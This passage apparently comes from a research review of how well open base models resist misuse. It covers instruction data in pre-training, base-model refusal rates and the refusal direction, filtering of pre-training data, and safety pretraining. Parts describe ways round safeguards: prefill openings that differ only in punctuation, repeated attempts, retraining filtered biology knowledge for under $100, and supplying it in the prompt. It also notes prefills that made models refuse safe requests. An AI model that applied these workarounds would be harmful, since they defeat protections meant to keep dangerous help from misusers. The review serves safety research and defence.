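Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed this practice early. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that, as with previous Qwen models, they had added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pre-training to improve instruction following and in-context learning. They also used existing Qwen models to filter the pre-training text and to write some of it. They did not specify how much of the 7 trillion tokens was instruction data. They still called their base models "unaligned to human preferences". This is accurate because preference training came later, but a reader could easily conclude that the models had never seen an instruction with its answer.

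Other developers have since reported similar choices. NVIDIA lists synthetic "SFT-style" data as a category of pre-training text in both *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the step in which developers normally teach a model to answer. NVIDIA has also published such data, which other teams use. Its maths, code and general SFT datasets make up 6.7% of the training mix described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). Instruction data from one company, including any refusals in that data, can therefore end up in another company's base model.

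Some teams wait until mid-training to introduce instruction data or chat formatting. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the last stage of pre-training for the Yi-Lightning model used 12.5% of the tokens and introduced early instruction tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes mid-training on public post-training and reasoning datasets converted to the model's own chat format. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports adding special markers for multi-turn chats at the same stage.

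The fullest account is *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. Of the 100 billion tokens in the Olmo 3 mid-training mix, 1.1% come from the instruction-tuning data for Tülu 3 and 5.0% from Flan, an older collection of language tasks written as instructions. About 8% more are reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length. The Tülu 3 and Flan data together come to about 6 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many as Zhou and colleagues used to turn LLaMA 65B into LIMA.

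The Olmo team added instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training, then found that they also improved the base model. The team trained one version on a mix that included this data and another on a mix of the same size without it. The version with the data did better on all six groups of base-model tests, and its average maths score was 48.7, compared with 43.1 for the other version. Developers who want a base model to score well therefore have a reason to include instruction data, regardless of their views on misuse.

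Olmo 3's developers separated the user's and assistant's messages in its training data with blank lines instead of the special markers usually used in chat formats. When they tried including the markers, the model printed them in its answers, and its score on grade-school maths fell from 49.4% to zero, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A user who types a question followed by a blank line is therefore already close to the format that Olmo 3 learned.

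In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed that mid-training can directly determine which instructions a base model responds to. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a 10-billion-token version of Olmo 3's mid-training mix, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the result. When they added "Think duck duck goose" to a set of maths problems, this model solved 17% of them, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original data. With "Think step by step", the model trained on the edited data solved 15% and the other model solved 12%. The old phrase still worked, perhaps because it also appeared in the data for the main stage of pre-training. The scores are low, but they show that a base model can learn to respond to an instruction, even a nonsensical one, before post-training begins.

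### Base models that answer

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths problems to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output had the form of an answer or just continued the text. When the prompt contained only the question, the three Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and Liu and colleagues wrote that these models "readily serve as chat models". DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 685 billion parameters, answered least often, and Liu and colleagues called it a "nearly pure" base model. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

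The Qwen answers were often correct, too. Across five maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when given only the question. Demonstrations greatly improved the older base models in the prompting experiments, but adding four of them here lowered the average to 23.8%. A conversation format borrowed from DeepSeek lowered it to zero. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why a bare question works best. They knew that the maths models' pre-training included question-answer pairs from chat data, but not how Alibaba had formatted them.

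Maths is a favourable subject for this test because two of the three Qwen models were built for it. The judge also ignored the quality of the answers. A model that answers every maths problem may still ramble when asked for a short story. Not all recent base models are like Qwen's, either. In An and colleagues' experiment, raters accepted only 5% of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's replies, although the standard was strict. Even so, poor instruction following can't safeguard a base model that reliably answers plain questions.

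### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful instructions. In 2024, researchers gave 100 such instructions to three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They used greedy decoding and counted an output as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The researchers later tested Pythia 12B, a base model that EleutherAI trained on a public dataset, and it refused 13%.

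*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models with no training beyond pre-training refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries from BeaverTails, a standard set. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models and found a much wider spread.

| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
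| Pythia 12B | 13% | 2024 experiment |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B | 48% on average | 2024 experiment |
| Several pre-trained models | 15–48% | *SafeEvo* |
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 47.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.5% | Peng and colleagues |

The three models that Peng and colleagues tested differ by more than chance would explain, since with 200 requests chance would move a rate by at most about seven percentage points in either direction. The Qwen3.5 base model refused nearly everything, and on direct requests it behaves like a model that has had safety training.

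Given that result, if the Qwen3.5 base model is hard to misuse, this is because it declines to help, much as an aligned chat model does, and poor instruction following has little to do with it.

### The refusal direction

The researchers behind the 2024 experiment also wanted to know whether base models have the same internal machinery for refusing as chat models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the refusal direction, they run the model on a set of harmful instructions $H$ and a set of harmless ones $B$, average the activations $\mathbf{a}(x)$ for each set, and take the difference:

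$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{a}(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{a}(x)$$

Most of what the two sets share, such as being short requests in English, cancels out, leaving the direction from the model's typical activation for a harmless instruction to its typical activation for a harmful one. The 2024 group needed only 32 pairs of instructions to compute it.

They then added a multiple of $\mathbf{r}$ to each base model's activations at one layer while it processed the prompt and generated its response. The three base models refused more than 88% of the harmful instructions, whether the direction came from the base model itself or from its chat version. They also began to refuse harmless requests, so the intervention made them more likely to refuse in general but no better at distinguishing what to refuse.

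*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports a related test without intervention, in which base models' activations lined up closely with the refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Chat models showed the same pattern. The paper infers that safety training uses a distinction the model learned in pre-training. This agrees with An and colleagues' finding that some base models could tell which requests to refuse after training on refusals alone.

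A base model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Safety training can build on this direction, which may partly explain why 100 safety examples have such a large effect. But the direction does not protect a model that nobody has trained to act on it. To raise refusals to 88%, the researchers had to alter the activations while the model ran, which a misuser would not do.

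### Where the refusals come from

The most obvious explanation for these refusals is that the base models' training data included chatbot text. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online since its release in late 2022, including refusals, and developers who have collected web text since then have collected these too. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came later, and many of their refusals in the 2024 experiment read like a chat model's.

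Meta trained LLaMA 1 on text from before ChatGPT, so it helps check whether base models refuse only because their training data contains ChatGPT's output. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were usually short and blunt, whereas those of its chat version, Vicuna, included long moral explanations. LLaMA 1's refusals often stated that it did not understand the request or could not help, a pattern termed "incompetent refusal". The refusal direction also transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna than between the base and chat versions of the other two models.

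These refusals may come from text written by ordinary people, since they cannot come from ChatGPT. Replies like "sorry, I don't know how to do that" are common on forums, and a model that predicts web text will reproduce them. The prompts also labelled the model's turn as an assistant's. Human assistants decline improper requests in fiction and in life, so a refusal is a plausible continuation. The researchers warned, though, that LLaMA 1 7B was a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction. Its replies that it cannot help may also be failures to follow instructions.

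Filtering is another possible cause. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pre-training data. If a developer removes pages on which someone helps with a crime, refusals make up a larger share of the replies that remain. But filtering alone probably has only a modest effect. Suppose that, of every 100 replies to harmful requests on the web, 10 are refusals, 30 are helpful and 60 are something else. Removing all 30 helpful replies would raise the share of refusals from 10% to only 14%. Filtering could not produce a rate like 97.5% unless it also removed nearly all the other replies.

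Synthetic and instruction data could have a much larger effect. A base model trained on text written by a chat model may pick up the chat model's habits, and instruction datasets often contain refusals, as LIMA's does. Peng and colleagues suggest that pre-training data may explain the refusals they found. Consistent with this, the Qwen team has put instruction data into pre-training for several generations, and its model refused most often. Some developers have deliberately written refusals into pre-training data, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025).

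The best evidence linking refusals to particular training text comes from Olmo 3, whose data is public. Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied the first words of the 7-billion-parameter base model's reply and let the model write the rest. When the reply began with an apology, the model tended to refuse, and its activations became more similar to those it produced when reading refusals from its own training data. This is weaker evidence than the "duck duck goose" experiment, in which the team changed the data and retrained the model. The activations could be similar because both texts are refusals, even if the training examples did not cause the behaviour.

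Outsiders cannot determine what causes refusals in most base models, because the developers have not published the training data and could have done undisclosed safety training before release. Human-written refusals in the training data probably account for some of the refusals in any model that treats a prompt as a conversation with an assistant. Qwen3.5's very high refusal rate is hard to explain without instruction data, chatbot text or undisclosed training.

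### Why the rates are hard to compare

The figures in the table are based on different requests, prompts and ways of counting refusals. The 2024 group counted refusals by matching opening phrases. This method misses refusals that come in the second sentence or use unusual words, and the group expected to miss some for this reason. It can also overcount, because a base model may write "I'm sorry" and then answer, or may be continuing a forum post whose writer is apologising for something else. A refusal may also have nothing to do with harm, as when Llama 2 mistakenly refused ordinary requests in Hewitt and colleagues' tests.

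A low refusal rate does not mean that the model helped, so *SafeEvo* measures explicit refusals and compliance separately, as do Wang, Dravid and colleagues. A base model that refuses 13% of harmful requests might answer most of the others or almost none of them. Pythia often wrote nonsense, so it probably answered few.

Prompt format can matter more than the choice of model. Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when one of the 2024 researchers put a short description of a chat with a helpful, polite AI assistant before the requests. Many of these were incompetent refusals. The description changed the kind of document the model was continuing, though it did not mention safety. The researchers had left it out of their tests of LLaMA 1 to avoid showing the model how to behave.

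The models also needed different formats. Qwen 1.5 handled its own chat format, but Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its chat version's format, so the labels in its format were changed. The average of 48% therefore combines results from three formats.

Prompt format may also explain an apparent conflict with the prompting experiments. LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful instructions, but in the 2024 study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B scored 3.93 out of 5 for relevance on direct harmful questions, which suggests that it seldom refused. The prompts for LLaMA 1 labelled a user and an assistant, while those for Llama 2 labelled a query and the place for an answer. The word "assistant" could explain some of the difference, although the models and questions also differed.

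### How far a refusal protects

A refusal rate for direct requests measures what happens when someone types a harmful question once, in the expected format, and accepts the reply. A base model that refuses 97.5% of the time is a real obstacle to that person, and a bigger one than a base model that gives a rambling answer. But whoever runs an open model controls its entire input, and base models are very sensitive to small changes in that input.

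Wang, Dravid and colleagues measured this sensitivity with XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language. They compared the effects of several short openings to the Olmo 3 base model's reply. When the reply opened with an apology, the model also refused safe requests, such as one about how to stop a Python program. Two other openings differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of the unsafe requests with one and 42.4% with the other. Developers cannot rely on a safeguard that varies this much with punctuation and spacing.

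Repeated attempts may weaken refusals further. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of getting an answer, 100 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one. But the attempts may not be independent, because Qwen3.5 may answer the same five of the 200 requests every time and refuse the others. The prompting experiments also suggest that demonstrations could turn some refusals into answers, though nobody seems to have tested this on the base models that refuse most.

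Some of a base model's tendency to refuse requests may survive fine-tuning on harmless data, though someone intent on misuse would choose different training examples. Llama 3.1 8B refused 47.5% of the requests in Peng and colleagues' test without any tuning. An and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on LIMA, which contains mostly ordinary answers and 13 examples of refusal, and it then refused 38% of the requests in their test. The two groups used different requests, so the figures do not show whether the tuning reduced refusals, but they suggest that some of the refusals after tuning came from the base model and not from LIMA's 13 examples.

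### Different products with the same name

Arcee AI, an American company, recently published three versions of one model and named two of them "base". The model has 400 billion parameters, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*. Trinity-Large-Preview is lightly post-trained and ready for chat. Trinity-Large-Base comes from the full pre-training run of 17 trillion tokens. Trinity-Large-TrueBase comes from the same run after 10 trillion tokens, before the company added any instruction data, and Arcee describes it as "what many would consider a true base model". In the model card, Arcee recommends TrueBase for research and for companies that want to do all of their own fine-tuning.

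The company needed the extra name because, as VentureBeat explains, developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pre-training. Comparing the two base versions would be a good but imperfect test of how much this data matters for misuse, because TrueBase was also trained on 7 trillion fewer tokens. It may therefore have less knowledge as well as follow instructions less reliably.

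Developers call any model they have not yet post-trained a "base model", but these models now respond to requests very differently. DeepSeek-V3-Base often continues a question instead of answering it, Qwen2.5 answered all 500 of Liu and colleagues' maths problems, and Qwen3.5 refuses almost every direct harmful request. A claim that poor instruction following protects base models therefore has to specify the model and rest on tests of it, because its developer may have taught it to follow instructions before post-training.

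## Training experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

Demonstrations and fine-tuning on ordinary answers can bring out what a base model knows, but they can't teach it a subject that its developer left out of the training data. A developer worried about misuse could therefore remove dangerous texts before pre-training, a method called data filtering, instead of relying on poor instruction following.

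To test whether filtering works, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, one on all the text and one on the filtered text, and compare them. This is expensive, so few such experiments exist, and most use small models.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest of these experiments. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens in a mid-training stage with more science and question-and-answer text. They wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling the most dangerous material, they worked with proxy knowledge, meaning fairly harmless biology closely related to the dangerous subject.

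Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selects which of the rest to remove. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so building the filter and running it on all the data added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

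The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of pre-training documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The weak filter treated the pre-training data the same way but used the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The team trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text so that every model saw the same number of tokens.

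### A test that models could pass by guessing

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when the team showed them only the options, without the questions. A filtered model could therefore score well on this test while knowing very little.

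The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a second version of the test in which the model never sees the list of options. The researchers compute the probability that the model gives to each possible answer $a$ after the question, adjust for the answer's length $|a|$, and count the highest as the model's choice:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{|a|} \log P(a \mid \text{question})$$

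| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology proxy, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the options were hidden, but stayed 9 or 10 points above it when the options were shown. In that second case, the filters removed only 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Some of the remaining advantage may come from ordinary biology knowledge that helps to rule out wrong answers, and some may come from guessing tricks that the team's clean-up missed.

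The filters did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the average score on the general tests by about half a point, and the weak filter raised it.

### Knowledge without an assistant's manners

O'Brien and colleagues did not give these models any formal instruction tuning, because their tests did not require a fluent chatbot. They could still measure the unfiltered model's knowledge. When the answer options were hidden from the model, it did not have to write an answer, since the researchers could compare the probabilities it assigned to each option.

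The team also tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of some well-known open models, and the two versions scored about the same. On the 868 questions, OLMo 2 7B got 58.3% as a base model and 56.5% after instruction tuning. Gemma 3 4B got 52.4% and 53.7%. Someone who judged these models by chatting with them would probably have wrongly concluded that the base versions contained much less knowledge.

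These scores are weaker evidence that someone could misuse the knowledge. Picking the right answer out of four is much easier than writing a correct explanation, and a base model might pick correctly but ramble when asked to explain. The models were also not the purest base models, because about a fifth of their mid-training data was instruction-like text. But researchers needed little effort to turn a base model's rambling into answers in the experiments with demonstrations and with a thousand fine-tuning examples.

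Poor instruction following could also have distorted the comparison. If the filter had removed many multiple-choice questions from the training data, the filtered models might have scored badly because the format was unfamiliar. To check, the team fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them hardly changed, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge itself.

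### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to fine-tune it on what its developer left out. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives a lot of this adversarial fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens.

For comparison, the researchers used two kinds of post-training to suppress the same knowledge in the unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that text on the dangerous subject produces scrambled activations. The other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it. Attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.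 The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-breaking models.

The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not rise. This matters for base models because most people who download one intend to fine-tune it. A company that used recipes and travel plans to teach a filtered base model to follow instructions would be unlikely to restore the missing biology knowledge by accident.

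Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report that it takes roughly 305 million tokens of training to recover the performance lost to filtering, and estimate that an attacker could do this for less than $100 of computing. The 305 million tokens are at least 27 times as many as Zhou and colleagues used to turn LLaMA 65B into LIMA, counting every pass through their data. Teaching a model a missing subject therefore seems to take much more training than teaching it to answer questions. But it still takes far less than the model's original training, which used about 1,800 times as many tokens.

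O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting a comparable set of documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The cost could be lower, because the papers in the WMDP collection came from PubMed, a public database, and some of the money went on test questions that an attacker would not need. It could also be higher, because dangerous information is harder to find than the papers WMDP uses as a proxy for it, and a person without training in biology may not recognise it.

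### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

Demonstrations did not make up for the training data that had been filtered out. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 questions with correct answers before each test question, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' results, since a few examples show a model what kind of answer to give but contain only a few of the facts.

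A prompt can also supply facts that were filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of the excluded papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, even though they had not learned the subject in training. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, so the team combined filtering with circuit breaking. The combination resisted more kinds of attack than either safeguard alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

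How serious this is depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can simply read it, in which case the model adds little. A model might still help someone who finds a paper and cannot understand it. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract. High scores therefore show only that a filtered model can pick an answer out of a passage, not that it can explain a difficult method or notice what a paper leaves out.

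### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. An article about growing vegetables indoors might mention *E. coli* in one sentence, and the filter must keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant tokens. They chose to remove medicine and keep biology, a neighbouring subject, because they could not train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities.

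One study trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tested two forms of token filtering. In the first, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but training does not reward the model for predicting them. In the second, a placeholder replaces the medical tokens, so they never reach the model. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more of the models' biology knowledge than document filtering did.

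Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown in computing. A 30-fold slowdown on medicine means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that used a thirtieth of the computing. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and the placeholder method caused one of more than 7,000-fold. After some training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

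The pair also trained their largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model said bone cysts were a type of bacteria, then got stuck repeating the word "bacteria". On ordinary requests, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. They were nearly the opposite of a typical base model because they could follow instructions but had little medical knowledge. For someone who wants medical help, missing knowledge is a much worse failing than a base model's repeating the question, because changing the prompt format won't fix it.

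*Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, gives a further reason to filter by token. It fine-tuned a strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on a mix of mostly WMDP papers, then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's score on the biology questions. When the model was retrained without the most influential 10% of tokens, its loss on the test (a measure of error) rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in a small part of the text.

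Token filtering also held up better under fine-tuning than document filtering or unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to erase knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had gone through unlearning, while a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for document filtering over unlearning. The two teams used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures, so the size of the advantage probably depends heavily on how researchers test it.

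### Beyond leaving text out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to protect filtered models further by training them on false information, but it did not work. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with wrong facts and added the results to the mid-training data. The false papers slowed relearning slightly on one version of the test, but otherwise they often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspected that the rewritten papers had made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

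In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler method. They pre-trained models on text without medicine, but at intervals they ran the training in reverse on medical text, adjusting the parameters so that the model predicted it worse. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained on filtered text alone. If this carries over to larger models and to dangerous subjects, relearning would take much more fine-tuning, but users could still put the missing facts in the prompt.

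Filtering also deprives legitimate users of the knowledge, including the vaccine researchers who may need it most. A developer could train one model for them and another for everyone else, but would have to pay for both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, which adds modules to the model and arranges the training so that each module learns one sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Deleting a module then gives a model much like one trained on filtered data. A developer could keep the full model on its own servers for trusted users and publish the weights without the module. Fine-tuning restored the deleted abilities less easily than it restores abilities removed by unlearning.

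### What developers have done

Several AI companies have said they filter dangerous material out of their pre-training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies they looked at said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

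*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pre-training data. The researchers compared six ways of detecting this information, using harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate detector, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pre-training dataset, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate.

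They then trained pairs of models from scratch. At what they call a medium size, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Performance on general knowledge, prose, code, maths and natural science did not drop significantly at the threshold Chen and colleagues chose. The result is encouraging but modest, because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that advantage. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost third, but recommended that future work do so.

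When they added the larger, more accurate detector as a second step, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's score on the harmful questions. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to compare the detectors. Developers therefore can't rely on a detector's accuracy scores to show that a filter works, and have to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

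### Larger models

*Deep Ignorance* appears to have used the largest models of any published comparison that reports model size, but at 6.9 billion parameters they are small by current standards. The trend in smaller experiments is favourable, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further. Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and colleagues found the same for language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

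Maiwald and colleagues tested the trend on protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. These models don't follow instructions, but some scientists worry that people could misuse them to design dangerous viruses. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Removing viral proteins reduced performance on them more in larger models than in smaller ones, and barely changed how well the models predicted other proteins.

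Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost less than $80. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly concluded that attackers may be able to recover what the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out of its training data.

It is unclear whether relearning gets harder as models grow. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, larger models needed more data to recover, both in total and as a share of their original training, while in Rathi and Radford's they needed a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain some of the difference. Even if the cost rises with model size, it starts so low that it would have to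 rise a long way to stop a well-funded group.

### Missed documents and lost science

No filter catches everything, and a model may need very little text to learn something. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the relevant papers in tests, but those papers resembled the ones the team had used to build the list. The team did not measure how much the filter missed in the pre-training data, where the same facts might appear in a lecture transcript or an exam paper. They also trained their classifier only on English text.

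A developer can catch more dangerous documents by removing more text, and Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if it errs on the side of removal and the model gets enough pre-training. But removing more text also means losing useful text. Even the weak filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short. Only 44% to 58% of the documents that the keyword list flagged were relevant, depending on the test set.

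Filtering could do harm if it removes useful biology along with dangerous knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the main drawback of filtering too aggressively was that models lost ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences. Standard tests may understate the damage because they consist mostly of textbook questions. A virologist using a filtered model would notice gaps that a test of school and college biology does not cover.

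Rathi and Radford found that their placeholder method made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject won't recognise the questions it should refuse. After the same refusal training, models trained with this method declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely declined other requests. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

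### Skills that a filter cannot isolate

Biological weapons are well suited to filtering because much of the relevant knowledge is precise and comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. Computer crime is harder to filter because a person who can write ordinary programs already has much of the skill needed to write malicious software. A developer could remove texts about breaking into computers, but a model trained on millions of ordinary programs might be able to work out some of what was missing. Removing those programs as well would ruin the model for programming, one of its most popular uses.

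In its own account of the modular method, Anthropic suggests that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity and specialised code in their tests, and reported that deleting a module disabled the targeted ability and preserved the rest. But they measured how well the model predicted text on each subject, and had not tried the method on practical tasks or on a model as large as the best current ones. They therefore did not test whether a model that predicts cybersecurity articles badly can still write a working attack.

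Filtering helps even less against fraud, spam and hate speech, which need hardly any specialist knowledge. For example, a model that can write a friendly email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A filtered base model is therefore about as useful for these kinds of misuse as an unfiltered one, and only its poor instruction following hinders them.

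### From quiz scores to harm

These experiments all measure a stand-in for danger. WMDP-Bio tests biology facts close to the dangerous ones, Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, and Maiwald and colleagues scored predictions about proteins. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that making a biological weapon may require abilities that multiple-choice tests don't cover, such as interpreting images and using tools. Maiwald and colleagues add that nobody has a way to convert changes in their scores into changes in risk.

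The gap makes it hard to say how much safer a filtered model is. A model can score at chance on the proxy questions and still contain dangerous knowledge that the questions don't cover, or it can score well and be no more useful to an attacker than a textbook. The first possibility matters more to a developer about to publish the weights, since the developer could rely on a test that misses some of this knowledge and release a model that can never be recalled.

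OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b came closer to measuring danger. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained on unfiltered data, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering kept the model below the "High" threshold in biology or it would have stayed below anyway.

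## Training experiments that teach safe behaviour

Filtering pre-training data does little to prevent some misuses, such as fraud, spam and hate speech. For these, a developer can leave the knowledge in the data and add text that makes the model less likely to use it harmfully. If this worked, a base model would have some protection even against people who know how to get answers from it.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

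*Safety Pretraining* describes how a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 600 billion tokens. The team first used two classifiers to score each web page from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. It took the higher of the two scores because it preferred flagging a harmless page to missing a harmful one.

Pages that scored 0 went into the training data unchanged. For pages that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that kept the facts but explained the dangers, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. In one example, the caption of a 1920 postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. These rewritten pages totalled more than 100 billion tokens. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful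 and the other politely declines and explains why. It then turned the dialogues into articles on the ethics of such requests.

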